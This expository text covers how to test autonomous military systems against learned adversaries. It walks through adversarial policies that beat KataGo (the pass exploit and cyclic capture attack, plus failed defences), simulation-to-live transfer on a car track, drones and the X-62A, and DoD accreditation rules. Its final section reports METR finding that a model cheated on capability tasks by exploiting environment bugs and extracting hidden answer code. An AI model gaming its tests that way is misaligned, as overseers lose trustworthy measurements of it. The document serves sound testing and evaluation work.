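People have also tried to reproduce a learned opponent's strategy, and the best-documented case comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human, chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Its developers measure the size of the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

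Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. An attacker could query KataGo's network for its move in any position but couldn't see the network's weights. Training the first successful attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, but lost to human amateurs.

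The attacker secured one corner of the board and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo evaluated its position as winning and passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. Human players would then have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them, so KataGo would have won. Under the computer rules, the stones stayed on the board and KataGo got no points for the territory around them. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, with an average predicted winning margin of about 135 points.

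Some Go players objected that the attack exploited a scoring convention and had little to do with Go. Wang and colleagues replied that these rules were among the most common in KataGo's training, and that they had switched off the options that make it pass as a human would. Wang accepted in an online discussion that the attacker "wins via a technicality", but said KataGo's training had covered this. A participant in another discussion, *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, thought the training rules were closer to human practice than the strictest computer rules, though not the rules people normally use.

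Both sides have a point, because they have different games in mind. The win is an artifact of the scoring to somebody who wants to know how KataGo would do against people, but a real failure by KataGo to somebody who will use it under computer rules. Military testers could have the same argument about a rule that ends an engagement when blue stops firing, unless they agree beforehand which real engagement the simulation represents.

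### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result. The old attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained a new one with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The new attacker learned a different strategy. It builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround the group with a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

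The new attacker won all 1,048 games against the modified KataGo without search, and 1,007 of 1,052 when KataGo used 4,096 visits, more than enough to beat the best human players. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, so its wins didn't depend on the modified version's restriction on passing. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. The attacker won these games by capturing stones, so the scoring objection doesn't apply to them.

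Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors and a strong Go player, learned the strategy by studying records of the attacker's games. According to the project's *Human games* page, he had no help from a program while playing. He won 14 of 15 games on a public Go server against the strongest program then available there, which had no connection to the research team. He beat it again after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He also defeated KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits.

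Other people later used the same attack on several Go programs. The learned attacker won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, perhaps because it chose its moves as if they played like KataGo. Pelrine played too few games against Leela Zero to compare win rates, but he could adapt the attack to whatever his opponent did. In military testing, people may therefore be able to use a tactic more effectively than the agent that discovered it.

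Pelrine's wins show that a player can carry out the strategy without superhuman speed, an exact sequence of moves, or access to the opponent's network. It is unclear whether anyone would have discovered it unaided. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

In a combat simulator, unlike in Go, people can also reproduce an artifact. If human crews steered the red boats in the harbour simulator, they could jump the boom too. Their success would show that the tactic does not depend on humanly impossible reactions, or on leaked information if their displays contained none, but a real boom would still stop the boats.

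### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started about one in a thousand of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. By the following May, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

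Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They found successful new attacks on all of them:

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
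|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, to December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing.

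The cyclic attacks differed mainly in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues found that people could barely tell some of them apart and could defend against each about equally well, while KataGo had to learn almost every variation separately. So if blue's developers say they have fixed a weakness, a tester should ask people to try variations of the tactic as well as the recorded version.

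### When people can't reproduce a tactic

Pelrine also tried to reproduce the newer attacks, with uneven results. Against the vision transformer, he found the cyclic attack the easiest to carry out. He beat the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with one cyclic variant, but needed more than 20 attempts with another, even though KataGo used only 512 visits. That win included a double threat that the learned attacker doesn't seem to use, so he may have found a new version of the tactic and missed part of the original.

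A tester who had stopped him after ten attempts would have recorded a failure. Even 20 failures don't rule out a tactic that works 14% of the time, since it has about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row. The person trying the tactic may also lack practice or misunderstand why it works.

People may be unable to carry out the gift attack. Pelrine managed it when KataGo used a single visit, but several attempts failed at 256 and 512 visits, where the learned attacker still won 91% of its games. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the attack requires KataGo to search enough to favor taking the gift but not enough to detect the danger, and that the learned attacker can balance the whole board more precisely than a person can. If the real adversary is a human crew, a result like this is a reason to doubt that the crew could use the tactic. If the adversary has its own autonomous boats, the tester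 should see whether software limited to those boats' sensors and computing power can reproduce it.

### Giving the tactic to a human red team

A military tester can follow the same approach. Someone first has to write the learned behaviour down as a tactic, giving its purpose, each unit's role, the event that starts each step, and the conditions for giving up. *Are We Machine Learning Yet?* (van Oijen and Toubman, 2021) mentions similar work by Zaroukian and colleagues, who extracted general strategies from the individual actions of a simulated fugitive that had learned to evade its pursuers. For the decoy attack, the instructions could be: "One boat shows itself to the north. When the patrol boat turns towards it, the other boat heads for the pier from the south."

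Testers can use a simple script to check whether the description is complete before any crew spends time on it. When Wang and colleagues wrote simple programs based on their attackers' behaviour, such as playing random moves around the edge of the board, the programs did much worse than the pass attacker. The visible pattern was only part of what made the attack work. If a script that follows the written decoy instructions never wins, the tester should check the replays again for what the instructions leave out.

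The tester should also rerun the learned agent in real time, because people can't play any faster. van Oijen and Toubman found that some military simulators become inaccurate when they run faster than real time, as they usually do in training. If the agent stops winning in real time, the tactic may depend on such an error, and the human team's failure to reproduce it would not be evidence about human ability.

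The human red team then plays against the same frozen version of blue. Its members see only what the adversary's displays would show, and their messages and orders arrive with the adversary's delays. They need time to practise, as a real crew would have. The tester should let them change the tactic but record every change, because a win with a changed tactic doesn't show that the original works.

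A comparison group is necessary because good crews may win without the tactic. In an invented trial, the tester assigns crews at random to two groups and gives only one of them the written instructions. Crews with the instructions win 11 of 30 runs and crews without them win 4 of 30, while the learned agent, under the same limits, wins 40 of 100. The difference between the human groups is

0.37 − 0.13 ± 1.96 × √(0.37 × 0.63/30 + 0.13 × 0.87/30) = 0.23 ± 0.21,

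or about 2 to 44 percentage points. The instructions therefore probably help, though the trial is too small to show how much. If each crew plays several runs, the true uncertainty is larger, because one unusually good crew can account for many of the wins.

If the crews with instructions had won only one run in 30, the tester could relax one restriction at a time. Suppose they start winning when their display shows the patrol boat's exact position, but not when their messages arrive instantly. The tactic then depends on information that the adversary would need a better sensor to get. If neither change helps, the crews may need more practice or better instructions, and the tester should leave the tactic marked as unresolved rather than impossible.

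## Checking the strategy in live tests

A human crew that reproduces a winning strategy in the simulator has still faced only simulated water, radar and weapons. A live test uses real equipment on a range, at sea or in the air, so at least some of these are real. Each run costs far more than a simulated one, and the tester can usually try only a few strategies. The harbour examples and their numbers are again invented.

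### Choosing which wins to try

The navy has 20 strategies that win in simulation and can test only eight of them at sea. To learn how far to trust simulated wins in general, it should choose the eight at random. The share of the eight that succeeds is then an estimate of the transfer rate, the share of strategies successful in simulation that also succeed live.

If five of the eight succeed, the estimated success rate is 62.5%. The exact 95% binomial interval, which treats the 20 strategies as drawn from a large set, runs from about 24% to 91%. If the navy cares only about these 20 strategies, the interval narrows to between 7 and 17 successes, or 35% to 85%, because it has already tried eight of them. Estimating the rate for the larger set to within about 10 percentage points either way would require testing roughly 90 strategies.

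A commander deciding whether to send the patrol boat out next month may care more about the worst attack than the average one. It then makes sense to test the most worrying strategies, but their success rate is a biased estimate for the rest and could be too high or too low. Strategies that an expert panel found plausible probably transfer better than average, while those with the highest simulated win rates are more likely to have won because of simulator errors.

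The navy can do some of both if it counts the two groups separately. Suppose it tries the five most worrying strategies and four succeed, then draws three of the other 15 at random and one succeeds. That is again five of eight, but the three have to represent 15, so the estimated transfer rate is

(4 + 15 × 1/3) / 20 = 45%.

One more success among those three would have raised it to 70%, so the estimate is very rough.

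A random draw may also pick a strategy that is too dangerous to try. The navy should keep it in the count as untested, because replacing it with an easier one would bias the sample. If the navy can try only six of the eight and four succeed, the success rate for all eight is between 50% and 75%. The navy should report which strategies it discarded before the draw. If earlier checks removed the boom jumps, the transfer rate applies only to the strategies that passed those checks.

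### How often to try each one

Testing each strategy live only once can make a perfect simulator look inaccurate. If eight strategies each win 60% of their simulated runs and the simulator is exactly right, one live attempt at each will produce 4.8 wins on average. Five wins out of eight would therefore be no evidence of a gap between simulation and reality.

Counting a strategy as successful if it wins any of three attempts has the opposite problem. A strategy that wins 60% of its runs would pass 94% of the time, but one that wins only 20% would still pass 49% of the time. It is better to repeat each strategy, compare its live win rate with its simulated one, and decide before the test what live win rate counts as success. With a fixed number of runs, the navy has to choose between trying more strategies and learning more about each one.

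### From simulation to a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested simulated failures of an automated car on a test track in California. The car, which ran the open-source driving program Apollo, had to turn right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and then continued. In simulation, Fremont and colleagues varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. They counted a case as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which happened in 2% of 1,294 cases.

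They chose seven cases for the track by looking at plots of these results. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but resembled unsafe cases, and two had been comfortably safe. The selection wasn't random, and the track's equipment influenced it because some of the unsafe cases, in which the pedestrian set off late, were harder to recreate.

A motorised platform pulled a dummy pedestrian across the real road. Cases that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe again in five of eight runs, and in one of those five the car hit the dummy. Only one of the 15 runs of cases that were safe in simulation was unsafe, so the simulation was useful for choosing what to try. But in that run the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. A tester who tries only simulated failures would miss cases like this, so the navy should also try a few strategies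 that lose in simulation.

The interval of 24% to 91% for the navy's five successes out of eight doesn't apply to the five unsafe runs out of eight, because those eight runs cover only two cases. Each case produced at least two unsafe runs.

Some of the mismatch came from how the team ran the tests. The platform couldn't start automatically at the right moment, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. GPS errors could also shift the car's starting position. Other possible causes were in the simulator, such as sparser laser readings and different computing hardware, which changed the software's timing. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope.

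Fremont and colleagues simulated the conditions recorded in several track runs five more times each to remove the effect of imprecise execution. The real and simulated paths still differed by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds at their worst points, so poor timing of the dummy can't explain the whole gap. Military testers can rerun their own trials in simulation the same way, using logs from a range. For drones, *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes a tool called Surrealist that recreates real flights in simulation and then generates harder variants.

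Two runs of the same case could also be unsafe for different reasons. In one, Apollo apparently failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second, and in another its planning seemed to be at fault. The navy therefore has to check how red won at sea. If the southern boat reaches the pier because the patrol boat's engine stalled, the win is no evidence that the decoy works.

Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half a day for about 25 runs. At that pace, testing eight strategies ten times each would take more than five days if each strategy needed its own set-up. Coordinating several boats would take longer.

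### Faults in search-and-rescue drones

A newer study with small drones found a similar reproduction rate. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) tested software that controls search-and-rescue drones. Their tool injected commands at awkward moments, such as a pilot trying to take manual control during take-off. Of 11,160 simulated tests, 77 failed. The researchers traced the failures to 11 apparent faults, but three of these were mistakes in the rules the tool used to judge results.

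The researchers then tried to reproduce six of the eight real faults on a six-rotor drone, and four recurred. In one test the drone switched rapidly between two flight modes and nearly crashed before the pilot recovered it. They left out one fault because they couldn't control GPS conditions outdoors and another because testing it risked a crash.

Both faults that did not recur involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross. In simulation the drone ignored or delayed the pilot's command after reaching the boundary, but the real drone obeyed. Chambers and colleagues conclude that the simulated geofence was probably inaccurate. This finding is more useful than the overall rate of four in six because it gives testers reason to distrust simulated faults that involve the geofence.

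These drones and the car in California did not face an opponent. Training against an opponent favors strategies that exploit simulator errors more strongly than these searches did, so a learned red agent's wins could transfer from simulation to live tests less often.

### Learned agents in a real fighter

The best-known live flights of learned combat agents were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA programme behind the AlphaDogfight Trials. They used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The learned agent flew it as the blue aircraft rather than as the red adversary.

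The first live tests used simulated opponents and weapons. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 flight tests in December 2022, in which ACE's agents flew dogfights against simulated AI opponents. Agents from a separate Air Force programme fought a simulated adversary beyond visual range. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said there were no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

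In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks. Defense News (2024) reports that some fights started with the X-62A at a disadvantage. The aircraft flew defensively at first, then attacked, and later made nose-to-nose passes. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the two aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the AI but never had to during the dogfights.

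The software also had "safety trips", which kept the aircraft within its permitted flight envelope and helped it avoid collisions. Johns Hopkins APL built the simulated weapons and put training rules into the software. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes a speaker in DARPA's video as saying the agents never violated those rules.

The agents that flew were different from those that had won in simulation. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and the developers added one before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. In early test flights, pilots noticed that the AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that linked closing speed to distance, and engineers added it to the training. Shield AI (2025),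 which supplied some of the agents, reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

The War Zone reports that the teams reprogrammed the agents almost daily, changing more than 100,000 lines of code over 21 flights. Frequent changes are a good way to improve an agent, but they make transfer hard to measure because flights on different days tested different software. A tester who wants a transfer rate should freeze the policy until the live trials are over.

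When agents flew real aircraft, they kept the information advantage they had in simulation. Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the X-62A's agent received its data about the adversary from the adversary, not from sensors. No real enemy would supply this data. Search, an Air Force test pilot, also notes that the aircraft had not faced uncooperative adversaries or contested environments, where an enemy might interfere with GPS.

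### The flights since ACE's first dogfights

Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A in May 2024. Lockheed Martin later tested an agent for evading missiles on the same aircraft and says its engineers could update the agent within hours (The Aviationist, 2026).

In April 2026, the X-62A began using a real sensor to find its target. In a test series called HAVE HEAT, an infrared sensor in a pod tracked a crewed T-38 jet and passed the data to an AI agent, which steered the X-62A into position to intercept it. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights but does not give the number of failed attempts. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that a parallel series tested another developer's agent and stricter safety rules, and that the next upgrade will add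 a radar.

HAVE HEAT is better evidence than the earlier flights that a learned agent can cope with imperfect information. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* describes the infrared data as noisy and says experimental aircraft usually rely on simulated sensor data so that engineers can work on one problem at a time. But intercepting a T-38 is simpler than defeating an opponent that is trying to win.

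The X-62A flights show that agents trained in simulation can fly a real fighter through close manoeuvres without breaking its safety rules. They provide little evidence of how often a tactic that wins in simulation also wins in the air. Hefron and the head of the Test Pilot School declined to tell reporters how many of the dogfights the AI won, and Hefron said the purpose was to demonstrate safe testing. Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president, told The War Zone that the company's fighter AI wins 99.9% of engagements, but the published quotation omits who the opponents were and whether the engagements were live.

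The ACE flights also differed from tests in which a learned opponent searches for weaknesses in an autonomous system. The AI opponents in December 2022 did not fly real aircraft, and the opponent in September 2023 was a human pilot, so the flights are only indirect evidence of whether a learned red agent's winning tactics would transfer from simulation.

### Stand-ins and safety rules

The aircraft that play the enemy in live tests are rarely the enemy's own. The T-38, for example, is a training jet whose engines give off a different amount of heat from an enemy fighter's. If a sensor detects the T-38 at 40 kilometres, testers still need a measurement or a model to estimate the range at which it would detect the fighter. A navy that uses its own speedboats to play the enemy has the same problem. A strategy could fail because those boats are slower than the adversary's, or succeed because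 they are harder to see on radar.

Another problem is that safety rules often forbid the tactics that testers most want to try. Heron's agent in the AlphaDogfight Trials sometimes passed within 100 feet of its opponent, while the closest live pass reported from September 2023 was 2,000 feet. Under the trials' scoring rules, a gun at 2,000 feet did only 40% of the damage it did at 500, so the live flights couldn't test the most dangerous part of that tactic. Bill Gray, one of ACE's safety pilots, told The Air Current that every test was "low risk", which he defined as no riskier than normally flying an F-16.

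Software can also enforce limits by changing an agent's commands. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a filter that blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the aircraft within safety limits. The filter completed all 14 test points on the X-62A in September 2024, including some in which pilots deliberately pushed against the limits. A similar filter could make it safer to let a learned red agent fly a real aircraft, but it would alter any tactic that depends on crossing those limits.

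The tester can account for such restrictions by applying them in the simulator too. Suppose the range's safety officer makes all boats in the harbour stay 100 metres apart and limits their speed at night. The decoy attack wins 60% of its original simulated runs but only 20% once the simulation includes these rules. If it wins two of ten runs at sea, the result matches the simulated win rate under the same rules. Comparing those two wins with the original 60% would wrongly suggest that the decoy is an artifact.

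Sometimes the tester can check the doubtful part of a strategy without running the whole attack. To find out whether the ferry's wake hides a small boat, the navy could tow an empty boat behind the ferry and record what the patrol boat's radar detects. This is safer than sending a crew close behind a ferry at night, and the navy can also use the recordings to correct the wake model.

### A live system against a simulated opponent

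Testers can avoid some of the danger by having a real blue system fight a simulated red one, as the X-62A did in December 2022. A simulated aircraft can fly straight at a real one without risk of collision. Blue's motion, computers and software delays are real, but red's movements and everything blue detects of red still come from a simulator.

In the harbour, the real patrol boat could chase red boats that exist only as contacts fed into its software. If the simulator still contained the collision fault, those boats could jump the boom again, and the crew would see an impossible attack on a display that was working properly. The live test would not make the ferry tactic easier to judge, because the software would receive contacts from the old wake model instead of the radar. The table compares the X-62A's three kinds of opponent in the same way.

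| Opponent | What is real | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated aircraft, December 2022 | Blue's flight and onboard computing | Red's behaviour and all of blue's information about red |
| Crewed F-16, September 2023 | Both aircraft and the human opponent | Data supplied by the opponent, simulated weapons and safety distances |
| Crewed T-38, April 2026 | Both aircraft and the infrared sensor | Differences between a training jet and an enemy fighter |

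A mixed test can also leak information to red. The simulator needs to know where the real blue vehicle is, so blue usually transmits its exact position. Red should receive this only after the simulator has turned it into a realistic sensor track. Transmission delay also causes position errors. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a patrol boat moving at 15 metres per second is only 3 metres from where the simulator places it, but an aircraft at 300 metres per second is 60 metres away, an error that could decide who wins a gun attack.

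Some tests combine real and simulated sensor data. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* mentions such a "world-in-the-loop" method for drones. The navy could similarly add a simulated boat's echo to the real radar signal, so that the radar has to distinguish the echo from real waves and interference. A model would still determine the echo's size and shape.

The tester can check a simulated opponent by running the same attack with a real one wherever the safety rules allow. If real and simulated red boats produce similar results at separations of 100, 150 and 200 metres, the tester has some reason to trust the simulated boats at 50. The tester has less reason to trust them if something new happens at close range, such as the patrol boat's radar losing a contact below its minimum range.

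## Accrediting the opponent and reporting its wins

Replays, second simulators, human crews and live trials produce evidence about particular strategies. Before red's wins can count in an official test, somebody also has to accredit the red agent as good enough for that test. The tester then has to report sound wins, artifacts and doubtful cases to the people who decide whether to buy or deploy the system. As before, the harbour examples and their numbers are invented.

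### Applying the American rules to a learned opponent

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) contains the main US rules on accrediting simulations for operational tests. They cover any model that supplies official results in place of required live data, including models of threats. The manual doesn't mention opponents that learn, so the applications to red agents here are inferred from its general rules.

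The manual allows accreditation only for an intended use, and only in conditions where verification and validation are complete. For operational tests, the operational test agency makes the decision and has to set its criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will accept. A red agent can have at least two uses, which need different standards. If the navy uses red to find weaknesses for the patrol boat's designers, it can tolerate some false alarms, because somebody will check each win. If it uses red to estimate how often a real enemy would succeed, every false alarm counts toward the estimate. The navy might therefore accredit red for finding attacks by two small boats on version 4 of the patrol boat's software, by day, in waves below one metre, and state that the accreditation doesn't cover estimating a win rate.

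For programmes that DOT&E oversees, accreditation must come before the official runs, unless DOT&E grants a waiver. This is awkward with a learned opponent, because its strategies appear only when it plays. In a rehearsal, the navy can train red, freeze its policy, play a few thousand exploratory runs and check the winning strategies. It can then accredit red and start the official runs with new random seeds. If a new strategy wins in the official runs, the tester should report those wins separately, because nobody has checked the strategy.

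The manual requires live data directly comparable to the official runs, and a list of the measurements testers will use to compare them. Wins and losses alone are a poor choice of measurement. Suppose the patrol boat's radar detects the southern boat at 900 metres in the simulator but at 500 metres at sea, and red reaches the pier both times. The outcomes match, but the simulated radar is far too good, and red may be missing attacks that would work against the real one.

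Testers may not validate a model with data that developers used to create, fit or train it. If the navy corrects its wake model with recordings of eight tows behind the ferry, it needs other tows to validate the model, preferably on other days with different waves. The same rule applies to live trials that developers used to fit a transferability score, and to recordings of human crews that they used to shape red's behaviour.

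The manual also tells planners to collect live data in a way that minimizes extrapolation. Where they have no live data, they can try sensitivity analysis, more detailed models or expert review, but the gap may prevent accreditation for those conditions. Physical laws can justify some extrapolation, such as estimating the stopping distance of a heavier boat, but no simple law predicts whether a radar will pick out a small boat in a ferry's wake. The tester can measure how far a learned agent has gone beyond the live data. If the live trials covered waves of up to half a metre, and 50 of red's 80 wins came in higher waves, most of red's wins depend on extrapolation.

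When engineers connect several accredited models, the manual requires them to check that the models' assumptions are compatible. For example, the harbour's boat and barrier models could each pass validation on their own and still let a boat jump the boom when connected. The link between red's policy and the simulator needs the same check.

Reports have to estimate both statistical uncertainty, which shrinks with more runs, and systematic uncertainty, which doesn't. The manual allows rough estimates where live data are missing. A learned opponent is usually run many times, so its systematic uncertainty will often be much larger than its statistical uncertainty.

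### What to freeze and what retraining invalidates

The plans described in the manual must include version control. For a learned opponent, the tester should freeze red's policy, its inputs and action limits, the simulator, blue's software and the scoring rules. The tester should also record the computing hardware, because Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent could win on one graphics processor and lose on another.

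Retraining red produces a new opponent, even if nobody changes the training code. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, notes that the same training inputs can produce different models. Suppose the navy trains five red agents in the same way, and over many runs they win 10%, 25%, 40%, 55% and 70%. The average is 40%, but the 95% interval for the average agent that this training would produce is

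40 ± 2.78 × 23.7/√5 = 40 ± 29,

or about 11% to 69%. If the navy had trained only the middle agent and played 200 runs, the interval would have been about 33% to 47%. That narrower interval describes one frozen policy and leaves out the variation between training sessions. For finding weaknesses, the agent that wins 70% may be the most useful of the five.

Some earlier evidence stays valid after a change. If crews have carried out the decoy attack at sea against version 4 of the patrol boat, version 4 still has that weakness, even if a retrained red never exploits it. But the old win rate does not describe the retrained red. This table applies the same reasoning to other changes.

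| Change | Evidence that can still hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Red retrained | Validation of its boats, radar and radios | Checks on its strategies, accreditation and official runs |
| Blue's software updated | Validation of red's equipment and the harbour model | Checks on the blue model, red's training and official runs |
| Simulator fault repaired | The threat description and live recordings | Validation of the repaired part, red's training and official runs |
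| New estimate of the enemy's radar | Live measurements of blue | Validation of red's sensors, red's training and judgements about availability |

When blue changes, the navy can still run the old red policy alongside the newly trained one to see whether the designers have fixed the weaknesses the old one exploited.

Evidence can become outdated even when nobody announces a change. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that established methods assume the system under test stays the same. An AI agent that keeps a memory between sessions can differ from the one that testers examined a week earlier. The paper concerns systems that help commanders, but a red agent that stores information from earlier games has the same problem. The tester can reset the agent's memory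 before every run or save it as part of the frozen version.

### What the rules say about adversarial testing

Manual 5000.101 is less useful for learned opponents than its subject suggests, because it concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until testing procedures for them mature. It was also written for the systems the Pentagon buys, not for the simulated opponents used to test them.

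It does require some hostile testing. Live fire tests, which examine a system's lethality and how well it survives attack, must include techniques for attacking AI. These include data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and evasion (deceiving a model into inaccurate results). A learned opponent would mostly use evasion. The kneeling robot that made its opponent fall over in simulated sumo is an extreme example of evasion.

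The manual directs testers to focus the accreditation of mixed live and simulated environments on how well they represent the American system and its surroundings. That instruction omits the adversary, although Manual 5000.102 still requires validation of threat models. A tester who followed only that instruction could have a simulation that represents the patrol boat and the harbour very well but includes an enemy boat that turns twice as fast as any real one.

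Manual 5000.101 also requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that they don't share with the system's developers. A similar rule could help with learned opponents. The navy could give the patrol boat's designers three trained red agents to practise against and keep two others for the official test. If blue beats the three familiar agents but not the two new ones, the designers have probably defended against particular attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

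The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives nonbinding advice on testing during development. It recommends adversarial testing with simulated enemy forces and AI, repeated as testers learn more about the system. It also warns that assumptions about the adversary may not represent real threats. Its section on adversarial testing is about two pages long and gives no procedure for distinguishing a real weakness from a simulator artifact.

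The guidebook also lists discovering likely adversary tactics as a benefit. This overstates what a learned opponent can offer, because its wins show what works against blue in the simulator, not what an enemy is likely to try. Elsewhere, the guidebook does warn against relying too much on simulation and calls it a complement to live testing.

These rules were still current in mid-2026. In July, the *DoW Manuals & Publications* list of the Department of War, as the Trump administration has renamed the Defense Department, showed both manuals with their original date of December 2024 and no changes. The only new manual in that series in 2026 covered cyber testing. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* showed no revision of the parent instruction, 5000.98. A revision may be coming, because GAO, the US Congress's audit office, recorded in March 2026 that the department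 planned to update its test and evaluation policies. But GAO had recommended involving testers earlier and giving them access to digital models of weapons, so the update may not cover learned opponents.

### Reporting 80 wins in 200 runs

Suppose the navy has repaired the boom, retrained red and finished 200 official runs. Red wins 80 of them. In 35 it uses the decoy attack, which crews have reproduced at sea. In another 30 it slips through a gap in the breakwater that exists only because the simulator's map is missing a section of wall, a fault that the rehearsal failed to reveal. In the last 15 it follows the ferry, and the navy hasn't yet measured the wake. The navy can calculate red's win rate in several ways:

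| Treatment of the wins | Calculation | Red's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count every win | 80/200 | 40% |
| Count artifact wins as losses | 35/200 to 50/200 | 17.5% to 25% |
| Discard the runs with artifact wins | 35/170 to 50/170 | About 21% to 29% |

The lower figure in each range counts the undetermined wins as losses, and the higher one counts them as wins.

Counting the artifact wins as losses assumes that red would have lost all 30 runs if the wall had been complete, but red might have won some of them with the decoy. Discarding those runs assumes that red would have won them about as often as the rest. That is doubtful if red chose the gap whenever the patrol boat was well placed to stop the decoy. Red would then have lost most of the discarded runs, and the 21% to 29% would be too high.

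Red's losses can also depend on the artifact. Suppose that in 25 of the 120 losses, red headed for the gap and the patrol boat caught it on the way. A tester who discards the successful attempts to use the gap but keeps the failed ones makes red look weaker. Discarding both leaves 145 runs and a win rate of 24% to 34%.

As with the boom, rescoring the old runs can't correct for how the gap affected red's training. After the navy fills in the wall and retrains red, red might win 20 of 200 runs, or 100 of them, so even the original 40% isn't an upper limit. Until the navy repeats the runs with the retrained red, it can report that the decoy attack works, but not how often a well-trained attacker would succeed.

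The three treatments also don't account for chance. If artifact wins count as losses, the 95% intervals for 35 and 50 wins in 200 runs together extend from about 13% to 31%. With 2,000 runs and the same proportions, they would extend from about 16% to 27%. Most of the remaining range comes from the 15 undetermined wins in every 200 runs, which more simulation won't settle, though a few tows behind the ferry might.

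Manual 5000.102 requires reports on a simulation to include its uncertainty, assumptions, capabilities and limitations, and the live data used to validate it. For a learned opponent, the tester should add the number of wins by each strategy, the evidence for each classification and the versions of red, blue and the simulator. The number of strategies can matter more to designers than the win rate, because the 35 decoy wins all expose one weakness, and a strategy that wins only twice may expose another that is just as serious.

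### How METR scored a model that cheated

METR, a research organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, had a similar problem when it estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) reports that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the task didn't allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

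METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, while the harbour's higher figure, 40%, is only 2.3 times its lower one, 17.5%. The harbour calculation adds up wins, but a time horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks, and discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of those tasks. A military tester can lose crucial data in the same way. If red used the gap in the breakwater in every night run, discarding those runs would leave no evidence about attacks at night, so the tester should check which conditions the discarded runs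 came from.

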